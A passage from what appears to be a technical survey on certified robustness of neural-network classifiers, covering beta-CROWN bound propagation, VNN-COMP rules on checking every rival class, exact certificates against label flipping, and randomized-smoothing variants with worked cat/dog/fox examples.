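Three of these cases cover every possible input: neuron 1 off, neuron 1 on with neuron 2 off, and both on. All three have a limit of 0.5, so dog can't overtake cat.

Each split adds a condition, such as "neuron 1 is on". Earlier bound-propagation methods simplified the neuron but still took the minimum over all permitted inputs, including those that break the condition. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds the condition to the bound as a penalty with an adjustable weight $\beta$. Any weight of zero or more gives a valid bound, so the search for the best weight can stop early. Once the verifier has split every neuron that can switch, the answer is exact, although the number of cases can double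 with each split.

The method bounds a single output, so the verifier treats the margin as an extra layer at the end of the network. To cover several rivals, it uses a matrix with one row for each. The row for dog subtracts cat's score from dog's, and the result must stay below zero. LeCates and Wu's (2026) verifier, Luna, stores its output requirements as a matrix of linear constraints of this kind.

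### What a check on the runner-up settles

The verifier has proved that dog can't overtake cat, but the example network is not robust, because fox can. When both inputs are 1, neuron 1 outputs 2 and neuron 2 outputs 0, so cat still scores 3, dog scores 2.5 and fox scores 4. Fox ties with cat at a perturbation size of 0.75, and dog does so only at 1.25. Checking only the runner-up, dog, would have falsely certified a radius of 1.

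A check on the runner-up can refute robustness, though, because cat is no longer the top class if some permitted perturbation lifts dog above it. The refutation has to be an actual input that anyone can run through the network, and a negative lower limit isn't enough.

The runner-up's margin is also useful for comparing verifiers. Wang and colleagues took 100 test images for each of two networks and bounded the smallest margin over the runner-up, using an attack for the upper bound and each verifier for a lower bound. On every image, their verifier's bound was closer to the attack's than that of SDP-FO, a slower verifier based on semidefinite programming. Their verifier took about 3 minutes per image, compared with 178 for SDP-FO. This comparison shows which verifier has the tighter bounds, but not how many of the images are robust.

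CROWN's original code lets users target the runner-up, a random class or the least likely class, or choose no particular target. A bound for one target is a valid lower limit only on the distance to that class, so an average over runner-up or random targets isn't a certified radius.

### Which benchmarks require every rival

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, requires tools to rule out every rival class to prove robustness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each problem file describes a counterexample, which for robustness is any permitted input for which the network predicts "any of the other classes". A tool proves robustness by showing that no such input exists. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the same rule in *The 6th International Verification of Neural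 Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The number of rivals varies widely between the 2026 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Classes | Rivals per input | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 2 | 1 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 100 | 99 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 200 | 199 | 200 |

In safeNLP the only rival is the runner-up, so checking the runner-up is the same as checking every rival. On the two image benchmarks, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a tool has 100 seconds per problem. If it checked the rivals one after another, it would have about one second for each on CIFAR-100 and half a second on TinyImageNet.

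The scoring makes it risky to skip a rival. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so one false proof cancels fifteen correct answers. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. In 2026 the organisers tightened this test. A counterexample that works only after they relax the output conditions by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it doesn't refute another tool's proof.

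The CIFAR-10 benchmark from the first competition, in 2020, has three networks with 100 images each, and pairs each image with one perturbation size and one target class. According to Wang, Zhang and colleagues' notes to the *β-CROWN* code, it became the standard benchmark in a few papers on complete verification. A "verified" result there means that the correct class stays ahead of one rival, whereas in the 2025 and 2026 competitions it means that the prediction can't change to any other class.

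Results on the 2020 benchmark are therefore good evidence about speed but weak evidence about robustness. On one of the three networks, the fastest version of Wang and colleagues' verifier averaged 118 seconds per problem and exceeded the one-hour limit on 3% of problems. An older verifier based on linear programming averaged 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36%. To prove robustness for the same images, a verifier would have to check eight more rivals per image.

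### The cost of checking every rival

With $c$ classes there are $c-1$ rivals. Wang and colleagues report that SDP-FO takes two to three hours for each one, and put the time to verify 200 images with ten classes at 5,400 hours on a graphics card (200 images × nine rivals × three hours). With 1,000 classes, a single image would take about 125 days, even if each check still took only three hours, as on these small networks.

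Modern verifiers are much faster, but some checks still take a long time. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN, which grew out of CROWN and β-CROWN, on 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained with methods designed to make verification easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or about 5%.

Networks with more rivals didn't always time out more often. The two TinyImageNet networks have 199 rivals per image and timed out on 2.4% and 4.0% of images, while two of the CIFAR-10 networks, with only nine rivals per image, timed out on 6.6% and 14.3%. The larger perturbation size used for those two CIFAR-10 networks (2/255 instead of 1/255) may have contributed to the difference, but the results suggest that a few difficult rivals can take longer to check than many easy ones.

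A verifier can save work by discarding easy rivals early. The ranges of the hidden neurons are the same for every rival, so the verifier can compute them once and then calculate a quick linear lower bound on the true class's margin over each rival. If that bound is above zero, the rival needs no further work. The verifier runs branch and bound only on the others.

*SuperSimple*, a deliberately basic tool that Kaulen entered in 2026, shows roughly how much quick methods can solve. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with tuned lines, and leaves the problem unsolved if none of them settles it. In the main track it solved 1,551 of 3,373 problems, but only 544 of these were proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. These figures cover many kinds of property besides image robustness, and they understate what quick bounds can do in ordinary use because the designers of some benchmarks, including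 CIFAR-100, had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

A verifier can also save time by choosing the order in which it checks the rivals. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* uses quick bounds to estimate which classes the network is most likely to confuse with the correct one, and checks those first. One counterexample is enough to show that the image isn't robust, so the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, draws on the same idea.

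The order in which a verifier checks the rivals can matter a lot. If only one of 99 rivals can overtake the predicted class, a verifier that checks them in random order reaches that rival at the 50th check on average. With a good estimate of which rival is most likely to overtake, the verifier checks it first.

Sorting rivals by their linear bounds can find a counterexample sooner than sorting them by the original scores. In the example network, the original scores put dog first, and the verifier would have to split neurons to rule it out. The linear bounds are −0.5 for dog and −1 for fox, so sorting by them puts fox first. Fox's bound is lowest at the corner where both inputs are 1, and running that input through the network immediately gives a counterexample.

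Ordering the rivals saves no work when the image is robust, because the verifier then has to rule out every rival. Discarding easy rivals helps with robust images too.

α,β-CROWN came first in the main track in 2026 and solved 3,164 problems. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with the AI tool Claude Code over two months, came second with 3,108. Like the other leading tools, both combine bound propagation with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues don't give a separate figure for image robustness, so the totals don't show how well either tool copes with 99 or 199 rivals.

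### When votes have different prices

A voting ensemble can protect a classifier against *label-flipping*, in which an adversary changes some of the labels in the training data. Levine and Feizi's 2021 defence sorts the training data without looking at the labels, divides it into separate parts and trains one model on each. The ensemble predicts the class with the most votes. A changed label can affect only the model trained on the part containing it, so it can switch at most one vote.

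Let $n_j$ be the number of votes for class $j$. If the adversary switches a vote from A to a rival, A loses one vote and the rival gains one, so the gap shrinks by two. The prediction is therefore safe against

$$R = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - \max_{j\neq A}(n_j + t_j)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changed labels, where $t_j$ is 1 if class $j$ would win a tie against A and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

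This certificate assumes that one changed label can switch any model's vote to any class. The gap to every rival then shrinks at the same rate, so the class with the most votes after A is the closest, as under Gaussian noise. The tie rule matters only when two rivals have equally many votes, in which case the one that would win a tie against A is closer.

Suppose that A has 50 votes, B has 30 and C has 28, and that A loses all ties. Switching ten votes from A to B ties them at 40, and switching eleven from A to C ties them at 39. The formula therefore gives a certificate of nine changed labels.

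Now suppose that we know more about the models. To switch any one model's vote to B, the adversary has to change three labels, but a vote for C costs only one:

| Rival | Votes | Switches needed | Labels per switch | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| C | 28 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

C is now the easier target, although it has fewer votes than B. The ensemble is safe against ten changed labels, but a certificate based on B alone would incorrectly give 29. That figure would be correct if each vote for C also required three changed labels.

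The table counts only votes that go directly from A to the rival, but the adversary can target B with fewer labels by also moving votes from A to C. Moving six votes from A to B and eight from A to C produces a three-way tie at 36 and takes 26 labels instead of 30. This doesn't change the certificate, because targeting C still takes only 11, but an exact method can't just multiply the number of switches by a fixed number of labels per switch.

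### Exact certificates against altered labels

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, calculate the certificate with a method called EnsembleCert. It takes a table of the smallest number of label changes that would switch each model to each class. For every rival, it then finds the set of switches that makes the rival win with the fewest label changes in total. The certificate is the smallest of these totals minus one.

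Trying every combination would take far too long, so EnsembleCert solves an easier problem for each rival. The rival only has to overtake A, even if a third class has more votes than either.

In the example, this lowers the number of label changes needed for B from 26 to 20. The adversary can move 20 votes from A to C by changing one label each, which leaves A and B level at 30. But C then has 48 votes, and it overtook A after only 11 changes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this always happens: whenever the easier problem understates the number of changes one rival needs, another rival needs no more than that. The smallest number over all rivals is therefore the same in both versions, and so is the certificate. The proof depends on the method checking every rival. If it checked B alone, it would report 20 changes, although B needs 26 and the ensemble's prediction can be changed with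 11.

The easier problem is a form of the *knapsack problem*, in which someone picks items with different weights and values. Here the adversary picks one option for each model. If a model votes for A, for example, the adversary can leave the vote unchanged, switch it to the chosen rival and shrink the gap by two, or switch it to another class and shrink the gap by one. The adversary tries to close the gap with the lowest total weight. A standard algorithm solves this in time that grows with the square of the number of models.

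For ordinary neural networks, it is very hard to compute how much an adversary must change to switch the output. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore use a theoretical result that training a network with infinitely wide layers is equivalent to training a similarity-based kernel method.

With strong enough regularization, which limits the influence of individual examples, one of these methods reduces to a sum of similarities when there are only two classes, A and a rival. Each training example adds its similarity to the test image if its label is A and subtracts it if its label is the rival. The method predicts A if the total is positive.

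Suppose five training examples contribute 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1, for a total of 10. Changing an example's label reverses the sign of its contribution. Reversing the 4 lowers the total to 2, and reversing the 3 as well lowers it to −4. The smallest successful attack therefore changes two labels, and the adversary finds it by starting with the largest contributions.

With more than two classes, finding the size of the smallest attack that makes a model predict a particular class is NP-hard, so the researchers compute lower and upper bounds on it. The lower bounds give a sound certificate for the ensemble, and the two sets of bounds led to nearly the same results in their experiments. For a single model trained on all the data, they can compute the exact certificate, because it requires only the size of the smallest attack that produces any rival class, not the size for each rival.

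### Gains over counting votes

Mohgaonkar and colleagues measure how many changed labels the prediction can withstand for half of the correctly classified test images. In two of their experiments, ensembles with a few large parts did better than ensembles with many small ones:

| Data | Few models | Many models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 labels with 10 models | 173 labels with 1,000 models |
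| MNIST | 356 labels with 12 models | 82 labels with 1,200 models |

On CIFAR-10, the smaller ensemble withstood about 26% more label changes with a hundredth of the models. Vote counting could not have shown this, because it treats each changed label as able to switch a vote. Even if all ten models agree, their votes can certify robustness to at most five changed labels.

The advantage comes from knowing how many labels an adversary must change to switch each model's vote, and it shrinks as the number of models grows. When the training data is split into many small parts, changing a single label is often enough to switch a model's vote, and the two certificates then agree.

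The results also cast doubt on dividing the data at all. For several datasets and types of model, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same type. On CIFAR-10, some of the single model's predictions were still certified at 1,000 changed labels, 2% of the training data, while Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500 in their evaluation.

The certificates are exact only for networks of infinite width. If a network's narrowest layer has $w$ neurons, its output differs from the kernel method's by at most on the order of $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with high probability. This difference goes to zero as $w$ grows, but a certificate for a real network would have to allow for it. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested EnsembleCert on networks of finite width, using a different method to bound how much an adversary must change to switch a model's vote.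 EnsembleCert again beat vote counting when the number of models was small or moderate.

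## Getting a larger certified radius from more information or a narrower definition of failure

The runner-up certificate for randomized smoothing is tight, but it must hold for every base classifier with the same class probabilities. A trained network is rarely the worst of these, so the true distance to the nearest adversarial example is usually larger than the certified radius.

Measuring something else about the base classifier can give a larger certified radius, because it rules out some of the unfavorable classifiers that the bound would otherwise have to allow for. Counting fewer kinds of error as failures can also increase the radius. Either change can affect which rival class determines the radius, so the argument for checking only the runner-up doesn't necessarily hold.

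### Limiting how fast the scores change

In the worst case for ordinary smoothing, the base classifier's answer jumps from "cat" to "dog" at a sharp boundary. Delattre and colleagues rule out this jump by assuming that each of the base classifier's softmax scores has a Lipschitz constant $L$. They average these scores over the noisy copies instead of counting votes.

A score that rises from 0 to 1 then needs a distance of at least $1/L$ to do so. Using a result from control theory, Delattre and colleagues prove that the worst possible score is a straight ramp of exactly this width. For a class with an average score of $p$, the transformed score $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change at a rate of at most

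$$K(p) = \frac{L\,\big[\Phi_\sigma(s + 1/L) - \Phi_\sigma(s)\big]}{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(p))}$$

Here the ramp starts at $s$, chosen so that the average score equals $p$. $\Phi_\sigma(s)$ is the share of the noise to the left of $s$, so the bracket is the share that lands on the ramp. The function $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. As $L$ grows, the ramp turns into a step and $K$ approaches $1/\sigma$, the limit for ordinary smoothing.

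Take a cat picture with average scores of 70% for cat, 20% for dog and 10% for fox, a noise level of 0.12 and $L = 4$. The ramp is 0.25 wide, or about two standard deviations of the noise:

| Class | Average score | Highest rate, any classifier | Highest rate, $L = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70% | 8.33 | 7.08 |
| Dog | 20% | 8.33 | 7.13 |
| Fox | 10% | 8.33 | 7.22 |

The new radius divides each class's transformed score by that class's own rate:

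$$R_{\text{Lip}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}{K_A} - \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{K_B}\right)$$

Each $K$ is the highest rate anywhere within a chosen distance $\rho$ of the image. The rates in the table, which apply at the image itself, give a radius of 0.096, about 17% larger than the standard 0.082.

The gain depends on how wide the ramp is compared with the noise. At a noise level of 0.5, the same $L$ adds only about 1%, because most noisy samples fall outside the ramp. The method is therefore most useful for smooth networks at low noise. Delattre and colleagues find that it helps most on images the classifier isn't confident about.

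### When the two rates differ

The formula for $R_{\text{Lip}}$ is not always safe. At a distance $r$, cat's transformed score has fallen by at most $K_A r$ and dog's has risen by at most $K_B r$. This guarantees that cat stays ahead only up to

$$r = \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)}{K_A + K_B}$$

The two expressions agree when the rates are equal. If $K_B$ is lower than $K_A$, the published formula always gives the larger number and so overstates the certified radius.

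Suppose that cat's rate is at most 7, dog's at most 4 and fox's at most 8, with the same average scores as before. The published formula gives a radius of 0.143, but dog could match cat's score at 0.124. Fox could match it sooner, at 0.120, because its higher rate more than makes up for its lower starting score. When each class has its own constant, a sound certificate has to account for every other class, as it does for an ordinary network with unequal slopes.

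Neither problem arises in the cat example if all the scores share one $L$. The rates are then nearly the same, the formula is slightly conservative, and dog is still the closest rival.

### Why the result is an approximation

Delattre and colleagues tested the new radius on LiResNet, a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.5 and smoothed it with a noise level of 0.12. For comparison, they ran a projected gradient attack with 40 steps of size 0.2. Each step moves the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, then pulls it back if it has left the permitted ball.

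The new radius gave a certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under attack than the standard radius did. Delattre and colleagues conclude that part of the usual gap between these two accuracies comes from ignoring how smooth the network is. Another part may come from the attack. They say that attacking the smoothed classifier directly or using a stronger attack would have been better, and that the measured robustness is probably slightly too high.

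They call the new certified accuracy an approximation because they don't have a proven limit on the local rates. They set $\rho$ to zero, which gives the rates at the image itself but not at the images around it. They also estimate the base network's local Lipschitz constant by gradient ascent, which searches for the steepest slope but can miss it.

The estimate of $L$ is the more serious weakness. If 4 were a proven limit for the cat picture, allowing for higher rates nearby would lower the radius only from 0.096 to about 0.094. But $L$ has to hold wherever the noise lands. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise at a level of 0.12 has a length of about 6.7, while the local constants that Delattre and colleagues report come from searches within 0.15 of an image:

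| Network and training noise | Estimated local constant | Product of the layers' limits |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, none | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet, 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110, none | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110, 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |

The last column is a proven bound, so LiResNet could have a real certificate with $L = 6$. The gain for the cat picture would then be about 8% instead of 17%. The proven bound for ResNet-110, an ordinary network, is useless. Even if the network's estimated constant of 19 were proven, the gain at this noise level would be less than 1%.

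### Gradients and extra samples

An earlier certificate, from *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, adds the gradient of $p_A$, which measures how fast the predicted class's probability changes at the image. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues independently derived the same Euclidean certificate in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. Neither paper uses $p_B$, because both build on the one-against-the-rest certificate.

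The worst-case classifier for the merged certificate has a single flat boundary, which produces the steepest gradient possible for a given $p_A$. A lower measured gradient rules out this classifier. The new worst case puts the predicted class in a slab with wrong answers on both sides, whose contributions to the gradient partly cancel.

At a noise level of 0.5, a picture with 70% of the votes for cat, 20% for dog and 10% for fox has a merged radius of 0.26. This rises to 0.35 if the gradient is half its maximum and to 0.49 if the gradient is zero. The runner-up certificate gives 0.34 without using the gradient.

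Estimating the gradient also takes many samples. For the method in *Tight Second-Order Certificates*, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. Even on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, the method gave no significant gain with fewer than ten million samples. For Mohapatra and colleagues' estimator, the number needed grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values. Their certified region extends further in some directions than in others, so it is not a ball. They report the largest gains for perturbations measured by the $L_1$ norm or confined to one colour channel, and only small gains for general Euclidean perturbations.

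Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that all the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier at one point determine it everywhere. If we knew them all perfectly, we could find exactly where the predicted class keeps more than half of the votes, but we would still have no certificate for a class that starts with less than half.

In principle, we could use gradients for several classes and treat the competing classes separately. *Tight Second-Order Certificates* points out that checking only the runner-up would then not be enough. Suppose the runner-up, dog, has 20% of the votes and a gradient of zero, while fox has 15% and the steepest gradient possible. At a noise level of 0.5 and a distance of 0.3, dog can reach at most 28%, but fox can reach 33%.

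The same work proposes *dipole smoothing*, a measurement that takes less computation. It labels noisy copies of the image in opposite pairs, $x + \varepsilon$ and $x - \varepsilon$. If both copies in a pair get a wrong label, a perturbation can't move the image towards both of them. The number of samples doesn't depend explicitly on the dimension, and the method gave modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially with a million samples per image. Dipole smoothing also uses only the votes for the predicted class.

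*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures the predicted class's probability under a second noise distribution and again leaves $p_B$ out. In the merged worst case for the cat picture, the flat boundary is 0.26 away. If we halved the noise level to 0.25, a classifier with that boundary would label 85% of the copies "cat". If the real classifier labels 95% of them "cat", it can't be the worst case, so the radius can grow.

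### Counting only harmful mistakes

All of these methods count every change of label as a failure. In many applications some mistakes matter much more than others, so a certificate can ignore the harmless ones. Take a picture for which the base classifier labels 50% of the noisy copies "cat", 22% "dog", 18% "fox" and 10% "wolf", at a noise level of 0.5:

| What counts as failure | What sets the radius | Radius |
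|---|---|---|
| Any answer other than cat | Dog | 0.19 |
| Fox or wolf | Fox | 0.23 |
| Wolf | Wolf | 0.32 |
| Cat drops out of the top two | Dog and fox together | 0.26 |

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, develop the certificates in the second and third rows. The user lists the harmful classes $\Omega$ for each correct class, and the radius for a correctly classified image is

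$$R_\Omega = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max_{j \in \Omega} p_j\big)\Big)$$

The proof is the same as for the standard radius, except that the most likely harmful class replaces the runner-up. Within the resulting radius, the answer may change from cat to dog, but it can't change to fox or wolf because cat stays more likely than both.

With exact probabilities, the cost-sensitive radius is at least as large as the standard one, because the most likely harmful class can't be more probable than the runner-up. The two radii are equal if the runner-up is harmful.

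Xin and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show how much the choice of failures matters. They certified one network, trained only with random noise, on pictures of cats at a radius of 0.5:

- When all nine other classes counted as harmful, 22.3% of the pictures passed.
- When only bird, deer and dog counted, 33.6% passed.
- When only dog counted, 50.4% passed.

The network classified 65.4% of all test images correctly in each case, since only the definition of failure had changed. Training the network to avoid the harmful mistake raised the share further, to 92.4% with dog as the only harmful class. Overall accuracy was then 67.3%.

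On a task with two classes, the certificate alone can't give a larger radius, because the only other class is always the runner-up. Xin and colleagues tested one such task, telling benign from malignant skin lesions. The share certified rose from 21.1% with the best ordinary training method to 34.4% with theirs, and that improvement must come from training.

### When the estimated cost-sensitive radius is smaller

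The guarantee that $R_\Omega$ is at least as large as the standard radius can fail once we estimate the probabilities from samples. Xin and colleagues compare their cost-sensitive estimate with the usual one-against-the-rest radius, which uses the whole allowed error $\alpha$ for the lower limit on cat's probability. Their estimate uses only $\alpha/2$ for that limit and divides the other half among the harmful classes.

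Suppose cat gets 9,000 of 10,000 votes, dog gets the other 1,000, and all nine rivals on CIFAR-10 are harmful. Merging the rivals then doesn't reduce the certified radius. The one-against-the-rest radius is about 1.23σ and the cost-sensitive radius is about 1.22σ. In general, the cost-sensitive estimate gives the smaller radius when the runner-up is harmful and has nearly all of the votes that the top class doesn't get.

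For pictures of cats, this happened with the network trained only with noise in 0.9% of cases when there was one harmful class and 22.1% when there were nine. With a network trained using Xin and colleagues' method, the figures were 1.7% and 18.1%.

Their procedure therefore computes both radii and returns the larger. Their proof doesn't cover the choice between the two, so the strict bound on the error probability is $1.5\alpha$, as it is when Däubener and colleagues switch between certificates. Using $\alpha/2$ for cat in both calculations would restore the stated confidence.

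If a separate sample has already fixed the predicted class, a single upper limit at $\alpha/2$ for the harmful class with the most votes is enough, as in an ordinary certificate.

### Keeping the right answer near the top

Search engines and image-labelling services often return several answers, so an attack succeeds only if it pushes the correct class out of the list. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) derive a certified radius for a list of any length $k$ in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*.

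To push cat out of the top two, the adversary has to lift two rivals above it. Dog and fox share the same pool of votes, so a perturbation can't give both of them the most that each could get alone. Checking only fox, the second-strongest rival, would give a radius of 0.23 for the example picture, but it ignores this limit.

Jia and colleagues account for this by bounding the two rivals' combined share of the votes. Dog and fox together start with 40%. At a distance of 0.26 they can reach at most 60.4%, so the weaker one has at most 30.2%. Cat still has at least 30.2%, so it stays in the top two up to that distance.

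For longer lists, take the $k$ strongest rivals. Let $S_t$ be the $t$ weakest classes among them and $p_{S_t}$ their combined probability. The radius $R$ solves

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big) = \min_{1 \le t \le k} \frac{1}{t}\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_{S_t}) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here A is the class that has to stay on the list, even if it isn't the top class. The left side is the lowest share A can fall to. On the right, each value of $t$ gives a valid upper limit on the share of the weakest of the $k$ rivals, because the smallest member of a group can't exceed the group's average. The certificate uses the lowest of these limits. With $k = 1$ there is only one rival, and the equation gives the standard runner-up radius. The equation has no closed-form solution for longer lists, so Jia and colleagues solve it numerically. They prove that the result is tight for Gaussian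 noise.

Their certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, with a noise level of 0.5, rises quickly with the length of the list:

| Data | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% | 58.8% | 67.2% | – |
| ImageNet | 46.6% | – | 57.8% | 62.8% |

Including the right answer among five predictions is easier than predicting it alone, even without an adversary, so these figures aren't evidence that the network is harder to attack than the standard certificate suggests.

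Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, apply the same idea to an adversary who can change a few pixels arbitrarily. They keep a random selection of pixels and blank out the rest, instead of adding noise. If the selection misses all the changed pixels, the base classifier receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The probability of any class or group of classes can therefore change by at most $\Delta$, the probability that the selection includes at least one changed pixel.

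For the example shares, cat stays first as long as $\Delta$ is below 14%, because cat can lose up to $\Delta$ and dog can gain up to $\Delta$. Checking fox alone guarantees that cat stays in the top two for $\Delta$ below 16%. Bounding dog and fox together raises this limit to 20%, because the two share a gain of at most $\Delta$. If the selection keeps 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, these limits allow up to 7, 8 and 11 changed pixels, respectively.

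On ImageNet, the method certified a top-three accuracy of 69.2% against an adversary who changes five pixels. Converting the Gaussian certificate into one for changed pixels gave only 9.0%.

### Letting the classifier refuse

A classifier can also abstain when its prediction is uncertain. Däubener and colleagues add this option to the base classifier, which returns "uncertain" whenever a measure of uncertainty exceeds a threshold. One such measure is based on the gap between the two highest softmax probabilities. The smoothed classifier treats "uncertain" as an additional label and abstains if that label gets the most votes.

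Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the application, so there are two radii. If $p_U$ is the share of noisy copies labelled "uncertain" and $p_B$ is the share of the likeliest wrong class, they are

$$R_{CC} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\max(p_B, p_U)\big)\Big)$$

$$R_{NCL} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A + p_U) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Within $R_{CC}$ the prediction is supposed to stay consistent and confident, so "uncertain" counts as a rival class and may be the runner-up. $R_{NCL}$ is meant to guarantee "no confident label change", so the prediction may become "uncertain" but not a wrong class.

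Suppose the option to refuse changes the votes for the example picture to 44% cat, 24% uncertain, 14% dog, 11% fox and 7% wolf. The runner-up is now "uncertain", and $R_{CC}$ falls from 0.19 to 0.14. $R_{NCL}$ is 0.39, and dog is the class that limits it.

$R_{CC}$ can also be larger than the original radius. If "uncertain" takes only two percentage points from cat but ten from dog and six from fox, it becomes the runner-up with 18% of the votes. Cat has 48%, and the radius is 0.22. Refusals help when they replace wrong answers more often than right ones. When Däubener and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy on CIFAR-10, the radius grew for 2% to 8% of the correctly classified images, depending on the network.

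$R_{NCL}$ was up to 20.93% larger than the radius without refusal. This figure is the average gain per image for one of the four CIFAR-10 networks, with uncertainty measured by the gap between the top two softmax probabilities. For the same network, $R_{CC}$ was 11.75% smaller than the radius without refusal. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the gain in $R_{NCL}$ was 13.67%. On ImageNet, the gains with the gap measure ranged from 6.78% to 13.23%.

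These gains are overstated because the proof for $R_{NCL}$ has a gap. It shows that cat and "uncertain" together keep more votes than dog. But the smoothed classifier compares the labels one at a time, so dog can win if the other votes are split between cat and "uncertain".

In the example, the stated radius is 0.39, but for some base classifier with exactly these vote shares, a perturbation of length 0.30 changes the shares to 32% for dog, 26% for "uncertain" and 23% for cat. The smoothed classifier would then answer "dog" instead of refusing. The largest radius that the original shares can guarantee is 0.23, the distance at which dog can tie with cat. The original classifier had a radius of 0.19, so allowing refusal still helps, but the gain is much smaller than the one the formula gives.

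The larger radius would be valid if the smoothed classifier returned a class only when that class had more than half of the votes and abstained otherwise, because no wrong class could then win within $R_{NCL}$. But the classifier would also abstain on this picture, where cat has only 44% of the votes.

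## Testing the bound with attacks and choosing their target

An attack puts an upper limit on the true distance, but the limit is close to that distance only if the attack searches well. Many attacks have to aim at one particular wrong class. If that class is far away, the attack fails or needs a large perturbation, and the model looks more robust than it is.

The risk is greatest when the attack and the certificate rely on the same assumption. In the earlier three-class example, the false radius of 2 came from the runner-up alone, so an attack aimed at the runner-up would seem to confirm it, even though an attack aimed at class C would refute it.

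### Attacks that ignore the classes

The crudest test adds random noise of a fixed length, with no target class, and checks whether the label changes. If the scores are linear and the image has $d$ values, a random perturbation typically changes a margin by only $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as the best perturbation of the same length. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, that is about 1/55. If the smallest perturbation that changes the label has length 0.5, random noise of length 10 would usually leave the label unchanged.

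A *universal perturbation* is a single change added to every image. The survey *Security Matters* (2018) describes it as an extreme example of an untargeted attack. Because the same perturbation has to work on many images, it can't be tailored to the boundary closest to any one of them, so its size gives a loose upper limit on each image's distance to its nearest boundary.

*Almost for Free* (2026) tests something similar, an attack that passes every image through a small optimized filter. The attack has no target class, but its results are concentrated in a few classes. When the filter changed pixel values by about 3% of their range, 39.1% of the successful attacks on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, produced the label "window screen". If the wrong labels were spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each would get about 0.1%. With changes of about 10%, the most common label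 was "swing", at 20.1%, and none of the five most common labels was the same as at 3%.

One class is very unlikely to be the runner-up for 39% of ImageNet images, so most of these perturbations probably crossed a boundary other than the runner-up's, one that this kind of filter happens to reach easily.

### What each loss pushes towards

Stronger attacks adapt the perturbation to the image. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes repeated steps that increase a chosen quantity, the *loss*, and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region. The loss determines which rival classes the attack raises:

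| Loss | Formula | Rivals that the attack raises |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | $-\log p_A$ | All, in proportion to their probabilities |
| Margin loss | $\max_{j\neq A} z_j - z_A$ | Whichever rival currently leads |
| Fixed target $t$ | $z_t - z_A$ | Only $t$, for example the original runner-up |

Here $p_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$. An attack on every rival class applies the last formula to each one and keeps the shortest perturbation that works.

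The formula for untargeted cross-entropy contains only the predicted class's probability, so any drop in that probability counts as progress, whichever rival gains from it. Its gradient shows how the push is divided:

$$\nabla(-\log p_A) = \sum_{j\neq A} p_j\,(\nabla z_j - \nabla z_A)$$

The attack therefore works on all the margins at once, weighting each by the rival's probability. For the cat picture with scores of 5, 3 and 2, dog gets 73% of the total weight and fox gets 27%. With 1,000 classes, the runner-up's share can be much smaller. If the runner-up has a probability of 5% and the other rivals have 15% between them, it gets only a quarter of the weight.

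Spreading the push this way lets the search explore several directions, but it can also keep the search from making enough progress in any of them. Tariolle and Yger (2026) call this problem *class drift* in *Opportunistic Target Selection*. They studied attacks that use a network's output probabilities but not its gradients. One, SimBA, tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the correct class's probability. Another, Square Attack, tries random square patches.

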